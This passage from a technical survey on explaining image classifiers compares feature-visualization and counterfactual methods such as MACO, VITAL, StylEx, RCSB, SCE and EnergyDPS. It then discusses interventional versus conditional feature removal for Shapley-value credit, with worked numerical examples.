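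Activation maximization also became simple, with no need for a smoothness penalty or random shifts. Changing an image to raise one unit of the robust representation produced recognizable features such as stripes. The same unit produced the same feature from different starting images, and the real photographs that activated it most also contained that feature.

Engstrom and colleagues object to the alternative of regularizing the search. Regularization mixes the prior's effects with the model's, and it may suppress features that the network uses. For example, a smoothness penalty can suppress fine stripes. The researchers describe their own visualizations as "fully based on the model itself".

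That is true of the search, but they also call robust training a "human prior" because it encourages the network to ignore changes that people ignore. The prior is now in the network's weights instead of the search, so, as with counterfactual training, the pictures don't explain an ordinary classifier that is already in use.

A robust network and an ordinary one may rely on different features. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested twenty adversarially trained models on five benchmarks and found that these models relied on backgrounds more than ordinary models did. The effect was strongest in models trained with the limit on $\|\delta\|_2$ that Engstrom and colleagues used.

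Moayeri and colleagues explain this with a linear model that predicts $y$ as $\langle x, \theta\rangle$, a weighted sum of features. For an attack limited to $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, the worst squared error is

$$\bigl(|y - \langle x,\theta\rangle| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\bigr)^2, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1$$

so training favours weights with a small $q$-norm. Suppose a background feature always equals the feature that determines the label. Putting all the weight on the real feature gives $\|(1,0)\|_2 = 1$. Splitting it equally gives $\|(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)\|_2 \approx 0.71$, which leaves the predictions unchanged on the training data but makes the attack about 29% less effective. Adversarial training therefore prefers to use the background as well. If the attack instead has a limit on the change to each feature separately ($p = \infty$, $q = 1$), both choices have norm 1 and the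 background offers no advantage unless it varies on a larger scale. A robust version of a ship classifier could thus produce pictures with more water than the ordinary version's decisions would justify.

Readable pictures don't show that a robust network categorizes things as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used a GAN to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers, drawn from four, disagreed. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made with it. The average had to be 50%, because each answer matched exactly one of the two classifiers, so this shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. A better test used 17 robust classifiers that had played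 no part in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also note that when earlier researchers changed pixels directly to make robust classifiers disagree, people often couldn't recognize anything in the results.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained coherent pictures from existing networks without retraining them. They used CLIP, which turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, and searched for a picture whose list points in the same direction as that of a description such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". Their method writes the picture as a sum of components at many resolutions:

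$$x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Bigl(\sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Bigr)$$

Here $P_r$ is a picture of $r \times r$ pixels, with $r$ running from 1 to 224. The smallest component sets one colour for the whole image, and the largest can set every pixel separately. $\tanh$ keeps the result within the valid brightness range.

At each of the search's 100 steps, the program makes 32 copies of the picture, shifts them randomly by up to 56 pixels horizontally and vertically, and adds noise. Three CLIP models score the copies, and the averaged gradient updates all the components at once.

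In an ablation, Fort and Whitaker added parts of the method in stages. Changing pixels directly produced adversarial noise. Adding shifts, noise and the three-model ensemble gave the picture some structure, and the multi-resolution form then made it coherent. They added the shifts, noise and ensemble in one step, so the ablation can't separate their effects, but they report that the ensemble helps only marginally and that a single model is enough.

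Part of the reason the multi-resolution form works is easy to calculate. Ignore $\tanh$, let $U_r$ be the operation that enlarges $P_r$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. One step of size $\epsilon$ on every component changes the picture by

$$\Delta x = \epsilon \sum_r U_r U_r^{\top} g$$

Suppose that each component is enlarged by repeating its pixels. If the gradient points towards brightening the whole picture evenly, the $1 \times 1$ component alone multiplies that change by $224^2 = 50{,}176$. A checkerboard pattern of single pixels grows much more slowly because it mostly cancels out in the coarse components.

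The method therefore makes broad changes first. It could still produce any picture, including adversarial noise, because the largest component can do so by itself. The preference for broad changes comes from the search and from stopping after 100 steps. This explains why the pictures are smooth, but not why they contain whole volcanoes. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why the method avoids adversarial solutions. They point out that one picture's spectrum, the balance between coarse and fine detail, resembles that of natural photographs. The multi-resolution form could explain much of this resemblance.

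The method makes several assumptions besides the multi-resolution form. Shifts and noise favour patterns that survive them. An ensemble favours features that all three models respond to, so it may remove a quirk of one model that an auditor wants to find. Fort and Whitaker also subtract 0.3 times the picture's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because the description otherwise tends to appear as written text in the picture. They add phrases about rendering quality and discourage multiple exposures. But if written words raise CLIP's score, these corrections hide that property of CLIP.

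In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images. They made pictures whose activations at a chosen layer matched those of a word such as "Jupiter". Many of the pictures contained writing that described the concept, even at the first layer tested, and the researchers did not suppress it. They took this as a sign that the model connects written words in images with language very early. A prompt telling an image generator to avoid text could have hidden that evidence.

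But giving more weight to the centre of the picture, to get one object instead of scattered fragments, introduced another assumption. For the bell pepper described earlier, this weighting would partly determine in advance whether the classifier appears to have learned a whole vegetable.

Wybitul and colleagues asked GPT-5 to identify the pictures. At the first layer, when they told it the category, it recognized about half of the animals and 70% of the seasons. Guessing among the four seasons would succeed about a quarter of the time. Without the category, it reliably recognized only animals. GPT-5 recognized many pictures that people would not easily recognize. The researchers also acknowledge that their regularization may sometimes hide real structure.

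A failed search is also hard to interpret. Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models produced particularly bad pictures for no obvious reason. Recognition collapsed in the middle layers of Gemma 3, but InternVL 3 showed no such collapse. Wybitul and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound because a failure may come from the optimization rather than the model.

### MACO

A picture can also be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. In 2023, Fel, Boissin and colleagues, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the usual regularized search put far too much energy into fine waves when they applied it to a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Their method, MACO, fixes every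 magnitude at its average across ImageNet and searches only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Bigl[s\bigl(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $r$ contains the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ contains the phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into a picture. The random transformation $\tau$ crops the picture and adds noise. Fel and colleagues searched the phases because people recognize objects mainly by phase.

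Six other classifiers recognized 64% to 96% of the pictures MACO made for one vision transformer, and 25% to 61% of those made by the older method. In a study with 174 participants, MACO's pictures helped people predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more, while the older method's pictures gave no significant benefit over seeing no pictures.

These improvements depend on how tightly the researcher constrains the search. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and noise, the average logit rose from about 5.1 to 11.7, but the images were further from real photographs of the class.

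MACO's magnitudes describe how much coarse and fine detail a typical photograph has, but not which objects occur together. They still limit the image more strictly than a smoothness penalty, because no score can outweigh them. Evenly spaced stripes across a whole image would put nearly all its energy into a few waves, so MACO can't produce them, although it could still produce stripes in a small region. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a spurious feature may require leaving the natural spectrum, and that such an image would do worse on their measures. They excluded learned priors from their comparison because a generator would score well on realism regardless of what it revealed about the classifier.

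### VITAL

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, generate a picture that activates the classifier much as real photographs do, instead of maximizing the score. For each class, they record the activations of each channel in several layers for 50 random training photographs. They sort each channel's activations from lowest to highest, average the sorted lists across the photographs, and adjust the generated picture so that its sorted activations match the averages.

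Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations of 9, 0, 5 and 2 in the generated picture, and the photographs' average sorted list is 0, 1, 2, 6. The 9 is the highest activation, so its target is 6. The targets for 5, 2 and 0 are 2, 1 and 0. The mean squared difference is 4.75, and the program changes the pixels to reduce it.

Matching sorted activations to those of real images discourages repetition, because a picture with ten dog faces has too many high activations in the channels that respond to faces. But sorting discards position, so features can end up in the wrong places. Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic anatomy in a generated image of a Persian cat and poor results for complex scenes, such as those with an ambulance.

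For an internal unit, Görgün and colleagues use the 50 image patches that activate it most, and weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. Without the weights, the picture for a unit that detects beaks might show grass, because grass often appears near birds. The weights also change the pictures of classes. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighted picture shows only the cap and the colour of the spores. The unweighted picture is easier to recognize, and they describe the choice as a trade-off between readability and faithfulness to the network's reasoning. Their main class pictures are unweighted, so a mushroom's stem may well appear because photographs of agarics contain stems.

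The pictures are much clearer than MACO's. For a ResNet-50 classifier, CLIP identified the intended class in 66.6% of VITAL's pictures and 12.9% of MACO's, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. Fifty-eight participants also rated VITAL's pictures higher. It is less clear how much of this reflects the classifier, since the method starts with photographs of the right class. Görgün and colleagues varied those photographs while keeping the classifier the same:

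| Reference photographs | Classifier recognizes the picture | CLIP recognizes the picture |
|---|---|---|
| From the training set | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| From the test set | 99.3% | 61.6% |
| 5 from other classes added | 100.0% | 61.0% |
| 10 from other classes added | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 from other classes added | 99.9% | 47.3% |

Görgün and colleagues present these results as evidence that the method is fairly stable. The results also show that the photographs affect the picture, and that the classifier's accuracy does not reveal this effect. Adding photographs from the wrong classes is an extreme test, but even replacing training photographs with test photographs lowered CLIP's recognition rate by five percentage points.

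VITAL's photographs can affect the picture only through the classifier's activations, so their influence is narrower than a generator's. They can't add a detail that no channel responds to. But if some channel responds to snow, snow can appear in the picture for "dog sled" even when the class's logit doesn't depend on it.

### Searching for real examples

Researchers can avoid synthesis by searching a dataset for the photographs that the classifier scores highest. Every picture is then real, and no optimizer can exploit the classifier's weaknesses. The search can also find watermarks that a generator would never draw, if the dataset contains them.

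It also reproduces the dataset's correlations, so the doubt about the bird on its branch remains. Wybitul and colleagues cite such confounders as a reason to synthesize pictures instead. *Probing the Probes* uses synthesis to compare two directions in a network's activations that are meant to represent the same concept, such as "boat". One direction was found using labels for whole pictures, and the other using outlines of the objects. Activation maximization with random transformations produced more water for the first direction than for the second. Both searches used the same hand-made prior, so the extra water must come from the difference between the directions.

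A dataset is also finite. Zhou and colleagues adapt the tilted distribution to a collection of $n$ photographs by giving photograph $x_i$ the weight

$$\omega_i = \frac{e^{\beta s(x_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta s(x_j)}}$$

Suppose one photograph out of 10,000 scores 2 points higher than all the others, which have equal scores. Tilting with $\beta = 5$ gives that photograph about 69% of the weight, so anything unusual in it will dominate the explanation. The alternative is to select every photograph above a cutoff and weight them equally. But high scores are usually rare, so many of the selected photographs barely pass, and a small change in the cutoff can change which ones are selected. In a two-dimensional example where both methods had the same average score, Zhou and colleagues found that the cutoff moved further from the original distribution than tilting did. The largest difference in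 the probability of any event was 0.62 for the cutoff and 0.51 for tilting.

Choosing photographs for contrast would make better use of a dataset than taking the highest-scoring ones. If generator A's proportions held for ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, about 13,000 would show a red patch without a branch. Comparing their scores with those of photographs with a red patch on a branch would give fairly direct evidence of whether branches affect the score, although the two groups might differ in other ways. For a rarer combination, there may be no photographs to compare.

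### What removing the generator changes

Unlike a generator, MACO's magnitudes and the multi-resolution form encode no information about where birds sit. If a branch appears in a picture made with one of them, it is probably there because it raised the score. A picture from a generator rarely supports such a strong conclusion.

This conclusion applies to the score, but not necessarily to the decision. When the score is a logit, the branch may raise the logits of all classes equally, which was also the problem with ECCCo's energies. The absence of a branch is even weaker evidence, since the search may have been unable to produce one. The argument also doesn't apply to VITAL or dataset search, because real photographs contain the same associations that a generator learns.

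Giving up a learned prior also makes pictures harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues compared MACO with their diffusion-based sampler on 100 internal features of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, after adjusting the methods to reach similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of pictures showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made it. MACO averaged 1.92 and the diffusion-based sampler 2.92. A clearer picture isn't necessarily more faithful, but viewers have to guess what a vague one shows, and their guesses depend partly on what they expect the network to have learned.

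## Keeping the generator but limiting what it can add

A generator makes pictures easier to read, but its own associations can determine what appears in them. Some researchers keep the generator and try to limit this influence by training it together with the classifier, confining the generator's edits to one region, controlling which edits the search may make, or keeping the pictures as close to the generator's normal output as the score allows.

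### Training the generator with the classifier

An independently trained generator can leave out the features a classifier uses. For example, a GAN may learn to draw convincing retinas without the small signs of disease that a medical classifier responds to, in which case no search through its outputs will find them. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman et al., 2021) therefore introduces StylEx, a method that trains a GAN to explain one particular classifier.

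An encoder $E$ turns a photograph $x$ into a latent code. The generator $G$ receives this code along with the classifier's output $C(x)$, and rebuilds the photograph as $x' = G(E(x), C(x))$. Training rewards realistic pictures and accurate reconstructions, as usual, but it also includes a classifier loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\bigr)$$

This is the same divergence as in the tilted distribution, applied to two lists of class probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives a retina a 90% probability of disease. If the rebuilt picture lacks the lesion and the probability falls to 5%, the loss is 1.99. If the picture keeps the lesion and the probability is 85%, the loss is 0.01. A lesion may cover so few pixels that the reconstruction loss alone would hardly penalize leaving it out.

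After training, a program searches for attributes that affect the classifier. The GAN controls each picture through a list of numbers called style coordinates, many of which each correspond to a single visible attribute. The program changes one coordinate at a time across many pictures and keeps the one that raises the class's logit most on average. It then sets aside the pictures on which that coordinate had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest.

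Lang and colleagues compared StylEx with the same search on an ordinary GAN. The table shows how many of 1,000 pictures changed label after adjustments to at most ten coordinates.

| Classifier | Ordinary GAN | GAN trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
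| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

This experiment changes the generator and keeps the classifier, unlike the planted tests of the 2016 method. The ordinary GAN could already generate the features that the face classifiers responded to, but it generated only healthy retinas. So whether an independent generator misses important features depends heavily on how subtle those features are.

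The 100% figure is less impressive than it looks, because training explicitly rewarded the generator for pictures that produce a given classifier output. In principle, the generator could earn this reward by adding a faint pattern that people can't see. Lang and colleagues have some evidence against this. People who had seen two examples of an attribute could pick out another 92% to 98% of the time, and everyone who described the age classifier's top attribute used the word "glasses". That study didn't include retinas, for which the evidence is that the top attributes matched known signs of disease.

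The classifier loss also does little to stop the generator from adding features that the classifier ignores. If the classifier responds only to red patches, the loss is the same whether or not a branch appears beside the patch. One style coordinate could control both the patch and the branch, and the search would rank it highly because of the patch. StylEx makes the generator less likely to omit a feature the classifier uses, but someone still has to check which of the features that change with a coordinate affect the classifier's output.

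### Building the classifier into the generator

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* goes further with a method called C-VCE. A diffusion model predicts the noise in a picture with a network that compresses the picture and then expands it. C-VCE puts a small classifier at the narrowest point of this network. The classifier predicts named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", and the rest of the network uses them to predict the noise. To make a counterfactual, a user changes "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the model removes noise from the picture under the new setting. A mask keeps most of the picture unchanged.

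On faces, C-VCE changed the pixels about 31% less on average than the older method that turned mashed potato into guacamole, which was adapted to work on compressed images for the comparison. A separate classifier detected the intended smile in 97.9% of C-VCE's images, compared with 99.8% for the older method.

However, C-VCE does not explain an existing classifier, because it trains its own concept classifier together with its generator, on the dataset's labels. Researchers use a separate classifier, at most, to compute the mask and to count successful edits. If a hospital already uses a classifier, C-VCE can show how a new model associates concepts with pictures, but the hospital's model may associate them differently.

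This made a large difference when the researchers tried to add beards to pictures of women, a rare combination in CelebA. The older method succeeded 74.8% of the time and C-VCE 1.3%, according to the separate classifier. The researchers consider C-VCE's behaviour an advantage because the edited pictures stay consistent with the data. But the older method's pictures show facial hair, and C-VCE would hide the fact that the classifier usually labels it a beard.

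C-VCE's other edits also reflect the dataset. When the researchers changed "female" to "male", C-VCE removed makeup but kept long hair, since CelebA includes men with long hair. If a classifier judged sex by hair length alone, the edit would have to shorten the hair and could leave the makeup.

*Looking in the mirror* (2025) describes GdVAE, another model that combines a generator with its own classifier to explain its own predictions. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) removes the classifier entirely. Its method compares images of patients with images of healthy people, separates the factors the two sets share from those that distinguish them, and swaps only the distinguishing factors. The results are less sensitive to a classifier's biases, so the method is useful for studying a disease but not for finding those biases.

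### Restricting where edits can occur

A researcher can also leave an existing classifier unchanged and limit which pixels the generator may change. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) argues for this with a photograph of a jay that an earlier method edited until the classifier labelled it a bulbul, another bird. The edit changed the jay's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. A viewer can't tell which change mattered to the classifier and may pick the one they expected, which the researchers call confirmation bias.

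Their method, RCSB, edits only a chosen region. It uses a diffusion-like model that Sobieski and colleagues describe as mapping damaged pictures directly to complete ones, so the surroundings stay intact while the region gradually fills in. At each step, the method:

1. estimates what the finished picture will look like;
2. computes how to change it to raise the probability of the new class;
3. smooths and rescales this gradient, then applies it inside the region.

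The process can start partway, with some of the original content still visible, which keeps the edit small.

The estimate in the first step is important because an ordinary classifier is not trained on half-noisy pictures. The researchers measured realism with FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. In a test on about 2,000 pictures, FID was 46.4 when the classifier was given the noisy pictures directly and 27.5 when it was given the estimates. The other changes reduced it to 16.1.

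A user can draw the region by hand or name an object for another model to outline. The region can also come from Integrated Gradients, which uses gradients to estimate each pixel's importance. RCSB then adds up the importance within small squares and edits the squares with the highest totals. The table compares this version, which edits 10% of the picture, with the mashed-potato method and with RCSB on randomly assigned regions covering 10% to 20% of the picture.

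| Classes | FID, older method | FID, RCSB | Decision changed, older method | Decision changed, RCSB | Decision changed, RCSB with random regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 33.1 | 8.0 | 57.8% | 94.7% | 87.6% |
| Cheetah and cougar | 46.9 | 17.2 | 99.0% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 46.6 | 23.0 | 98.5% | 100% | 96.9% |

Sobieski and colleagues also report much better results on COUT, a measure from −1 to 1 that is high when a few of the changed pixels account for the new decision. For zebras and horses, RCSB scored 0.74, while none of the earlier methods scored above zero. But leaving 90% of a picture untouched improves scores on both measures, and the researchers acknowledge that the preserved pixels may skew the evaluation.

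The last column is more informative than the comparison with older methods, because if RCSB can change the decision by editing almost any region, a successful edit is weak evidence that the original decision depended on that region. In one case, changing either a cat's paws or its snout made the classifier label the image "tiger". Each edit shows that the new content was enough, given the rest of the picture. To find out which part mattered more, a researcher would have to compare how large a change each part needed.

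Within these limits, if the region covers only the bird, neither generator A nor generator B from the earlier example can add a branch, so any effect on the score must come from changes to the bird. Sobieski and colleagues write that one can then "state with certainty" which part the new prediction is based on, but they qualify this in their appendix. A red eye might change the decision only in combination with feathers that were already there. The generator may also change the eye, beak and colour together, and the picture doesn't show which of these changes was necessary.

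The restriction can also hide a shortcut. If a classifier relies on the copyright caption, an edit confined to the bird won't show it. Choosing the region automatically helps only if the importance map includes the caption, and the logit shift described earlier is a reason to distrust gradient-based maps. Kelly and colleagues build counterfactuals for medical images from causal evidence that they extract from the classifier, without relying on a generator even inside the region.

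Sobieski and colleagues also limit the generator's training data. They object to explaining an ImageNet classifier with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on about 5 billion pictures, because it may add things absent from the classifier's training data. They use a generator trained on that same data instead. This makes unfamiliar content less likely, but it reintroduces the problem of the horse's source tag. Zeid and Bender chose a generator trained on a wider range of images for the opposite reason. Researchers have to decide which error would be worse for their question.

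### Restricting how the search chooses edits

Bender and colleagues planted a flaw similar to the copyright caption that RCSB treats as clutter. They started from criteria that Swartout and Moore proposed in 1993 for explaining expert systems. They take fidelity to mean that the change is plausible and the classifier responds to it robustly, understandability to mean that the change affects few features, and sufficiency to mean that the same picture gets several different counterfactuals. Their method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), has a mechanism for each criterion.

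In SCE, a diffusion model filters the classifier's gradient so that the edits stay plausible. The gradient comes from a smoothed copy of the classifier, like the one Zeid and Bender use. After every step, SCE restores the parts of the picture that changed little, so the edit stays concentrated. Once it has found one counterfactual, it locks the features that changed and searches for another. If removing a bow tie changed the decision the first time, the second counterfactual has to keep the bow tie and change something else.

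The lock is there because a single counterfactual, however realistic, may show one legitimate reason for a decision without revealing a shortcut the classifier also uses. For a classifier of blond hair, SCE found one counterfactual that darkened the hair and another that changed features associated with sex, for example by adding a beard. The second suggests that the classifier had learned that blond people in its data were mostly women.

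Bender and colleagues tested SCE on classifiers with known flaws. In a face dataset, they added a mark like a copyright tag that usually appeared with a smile. In an artificial dataset called Square, the brightness of a small square determined the label, but the brightness of the background usually agreed with it, and the classifier learned to use the background. The third dataset contained tissue images in which the diagnosis was correlated with the hospital the image came from.

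To test whether the explanations were useful, the researchers simulated a user who knew the correct answers. This user examined the counterfactuals and supplied corrected training data, and the researchers retrained the classifier. The table shows the percentage of errors that retraining removed on data without the planted correlation. A negative number means errors increased. ACE, DiME and FastDiME are earlier counterfactual methods that also use diffusion models.

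| Method | Smile with tag | Square | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 37.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| DiME | 3.0 | 9.3 | −3.8 |
| FastDiME | 8.3 | −3.3 | 16.3 |
| SCE | 69.6 | 93.4 | 22.0 |

They also checked each counterfactual on a second copy of the classifier, trained from different starting weights to imitate the original. On the faces with tags, all of SCE's successful counterfactuals changed the copy's decision too, compared with 55.9% for ACE and less than 15% for the others. Like Zeid and Bender's similar test, this test favours a method that searches with a smoothed copy. A sharp sensitivity in the original classifier would count as an error here, though it could matter to someone auditing that classifier. On the tissue images, SCE changed the decision in only 53% of attempts.

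To test whether the generator was necessary, Bender and colleagues removed it and kept the rest of the method. On Square, the share of counterfactuals that also changed the copy's decision fell from 96.1% to 41.4%, and the share of errors removed by retraining fell from 93.4% to 32.8%. This is some of the best evidence for keeping a generator, because it improved the repaired classifier and not just the look of the pictures. But Square is an easy case because its pictures vary only in two brightnesses and the position of the square, so a generator that has learned them can add almost nothing irrelevant.

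In all these tests, the planted flaw also appeared in the data. A generator that had learned the dataset could therefore draw it, so the results don't show how SCE would perform with a generator that couldn't. The lock also can't separate features that the generator always changes together. If the first counterfactual adds a red patch and a branch, the second can't add either, and the viewer still doesn't know which one mattered.

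*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, points out that SCE's restrictions work only for features in separate parts of a picture, and so not for a feature like age, which affects a whole face. The new method, DiDAE, changes a picture's internal representation in a large vision model along one direction at a time, then uses a diffusion model to draw the result. It ranks the directions by how often the drawn pictures change the real classifier's decision.

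In a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, DiDAE found a direction that was automatically labeled "tracks". Comparing pictures before and after the edit showed that the direction represented a central view down a receding track, rather than rails in general. Retraining the classifier with these counterfactuals raised its average accuracy across groups with and without this feature from 96.4% to 97.2%. Checking the real classifier rules out directions that have no effect on it, but the diffusion model can still make extra changes when it turns a direction into a picture.

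### Sampling the tilted distribution

Zhou and colleagues instead use EnergyDPS to try to sample directly from the tilted distribution, without a prompt to restrict the search or a second classifier to steer it.

Like an ordinary diffusion model, EnergyDPS starts from noise and removes it step by step. At step $i$, it uses the noisy picture $x_i$ to estimate the finished picture $\hat{x}_0$, and the diffusion model proposes a slightly cleaner picture $x'_{i-1}$. The method then adds a push towards a higher score:

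$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} s(\hat{x}_0)$$

Here $\zeta_i$ is the step size and $\beta$ is the weight of the score. This works for any score with a usable gradient and needs no further training.

The push is only an approximation. A noisy picture could still turn into many different finished pictures, and exact sampling has to consider all of them. The correct push follows the gradient of

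$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta s(x_0)} \mid x_i\right]$$

where the average is over the finished pictures $x_0$ that the diffusion model considers possible. EnergyDPS replaces this with $\beta s(\hat{x}_0)$, the score of one estimated picture. Suppose half of the possible pictures contain a red patch and score 1, and the others score 0. With $\beta = 5$, the exact quantity is 4.31. But the estimate is roughly an average of the possible pictures, so it may show a faint pink patch that the classifier doesn't respond to at all. The approximate quantity would then be 0. The problem shrinks as the noise disappears, but by then the main contents of the picture are largely settled.

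The researchers also switch off the push whenever the activation exceeds a set level. This prevents extreme pictures, but it means the actual sampler doesn't use a constant $\beta$.

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 DINOv3 features. To get these features, they trained a network to break the activity of one layer into parts that are each active for relatively few pictures. All three methods reached average activations between 15.3 and 16.5. EnergyDPS had the highest average on both automatic measures of image quality, although it barely beat DiffExplainer on one of them (6.78 against 6.75).

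In the rating study mentioned earlier, EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92 and DiffExplainer 1.95. The detailed results list four human raters, but these averages match only the first three raters' scores. With all four, the averages are 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79, respectively. EnergyDPS still does best, but much of its lead over MACO comes from one rater, who gave the two methods 3.57 and 1.02. Another rater gave them 2.90 and 2.77. EnergyDPS also did best in evaluations by two AI models.

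The generator may also have raised these scores. Raters saw four pictures per feature, and if the generator put the same object into all four, the shared concept would look clearer whether or not the feature responded to that object.

Another of their experiments suggests that the generator has plenty of room to do this. Zhou and colleagues added a second score that rewarded pictures for matching a description of a great white shark. As they strengthened it, the match score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the contents of the pictures changed markedly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They present this as a warning against adding other objectives to an explanation. It also shows that very different pictures can activate a feature about equally. Without the shark description, the diffusion model's prior determines which of them is produced. Replacing that model with one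 trained only on faces noticeably lowered the quality of the pictures.

The required activation also affects what the pictures show. For one feature, pictures with low activation showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court. At higher activations, a tennis ball appeared consistently and the surroundings varied more. Pictures at several levels are therefore more informative than the strongest ones alone. The feature may respond weakly to courts, or the court may appear because the diffusion model has learned that tennis balls and courts go together.

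RCSB's region and SCE's lock limit what the generator can change. EnergyDPS instead limits how far the classifier's score can pull a picture away from what the generator normally produces, so even perfect sampling would keep generator A's branches. Zhou and colleagues describe EnergyDPS as an approximation to an explanation people can understand, not a complete solution, partly because a natural-image prior can miss unnatural evidence.

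## Filling in removed features: explaining the model or the data

Keeping pictures close to a generator's normal output suits someone who wants to know how a classifier treats ordinary photographs, but not someone who wants to know what the classifier computes on any input. Much of the disagreement about generators comes from this difference in aims. The difference is clearest in methods that explain a decision by removing features, because the researcher has to choose what replaces them.

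### Two kinds of removal

Suppose a researcher keeps a set $S$ of an input's features and removes the rest. Interventional removal, also called marginal removal, draws the missing features from their overall distribution and ignores the features that remain:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[s(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Conditional removal draws them from the values that normally accompany the remaining features:

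$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[s(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ contains the values of the remaining features, and $X_{\bar S}$ contains random values for the removed ones. If we remove the bird but keep the branch, interventional removal fills the gap with whatever photographs contain in general, while conditional removal fills it with things that sit on branches. A perfect inpainter would perform conditional removal.

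To turn these averages into credit for each feature, many methods use the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team game. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes $v$, and averages over every possible order. With two features, the credit for the second is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\bigr]$$

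The classifier from the earlier worked example is a linear model with two features, and its score is 1 × (red patch) + 0 × (branch). The table shows its average score for a picture that contains both features when generator A fills in the removed ones.

| Features kept | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Red patch | 1 | 1 |
| Branch | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
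| **Credit for the red patch** | **0.90** | **0.835** |
| **Credit for the branch** | **0** | **0.065** |

Only the third row differs. Of generator A's pictures with a branch, 9 in 39 also have a red patch, so knowing that a picture has a branch raises its expected score from 0.10 to 0.23. The branch therefore receives credit even though its weight is zero. With generator B, red patches and branches are independent and the branch receives no credit under either kind of removal, so the 0.065 it receives with generator A is contamination.

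Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a more extreme case. Two features are always equal, both are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs the first. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Conditional removal gives each feature 0.25, so the unused feature gets as much credit as the one that determines the output.

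### What should the credit describe?

Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional removal is the right kind because a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. A researcher can set some inputs by hand and leave the others at their usual distribution, and the average output is then exactly $v_{\text{int}}(S)$. The researcher doesn't need to know why birds sit on branches. SHAP, a popular method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, defined credit using conditional removal but approximated it with interventional removal because that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with interventional removal, and they warn against "improving" it with better conditional estimates.

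One of the improvements they had in mind comes from *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019). Aas and colleagues want $v(S)$ to be the best guess at the model's prediction given only the features in $S$. The conditional average is the best guess in that it minimizes the expected squared error. When the known features carry information about the missing ones, interventional removal ignores that information and tests the model on combinations of features that may never occur.

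Aas and colleagues show that the choice of how to fill in removed features can matter a great deal in practice. They explained a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank transactions. Under their method, one group of features raised a customer's predicted risk the most, but under the usual version of SHAP, the same group lowered it the most. The correct credits for this model are unknown, so Aas and colleagues rely on simulations to argue that theirs are more trustworthy. But the simulations measure accuracy as closeness to the conditional Shapley values, so they can't show that conditional removal was the right choice.

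Aas and colleagues also write that it would be very odd to give credit to a feature that has no influence on the prediction, but conditional removal can do this. Shapley's rule guarantees zero credit for a feature that never changes $v$, but a feature can change $v$ without ever changing the model's output, as Janzing and colleagues point out. The branch in the table is an example.

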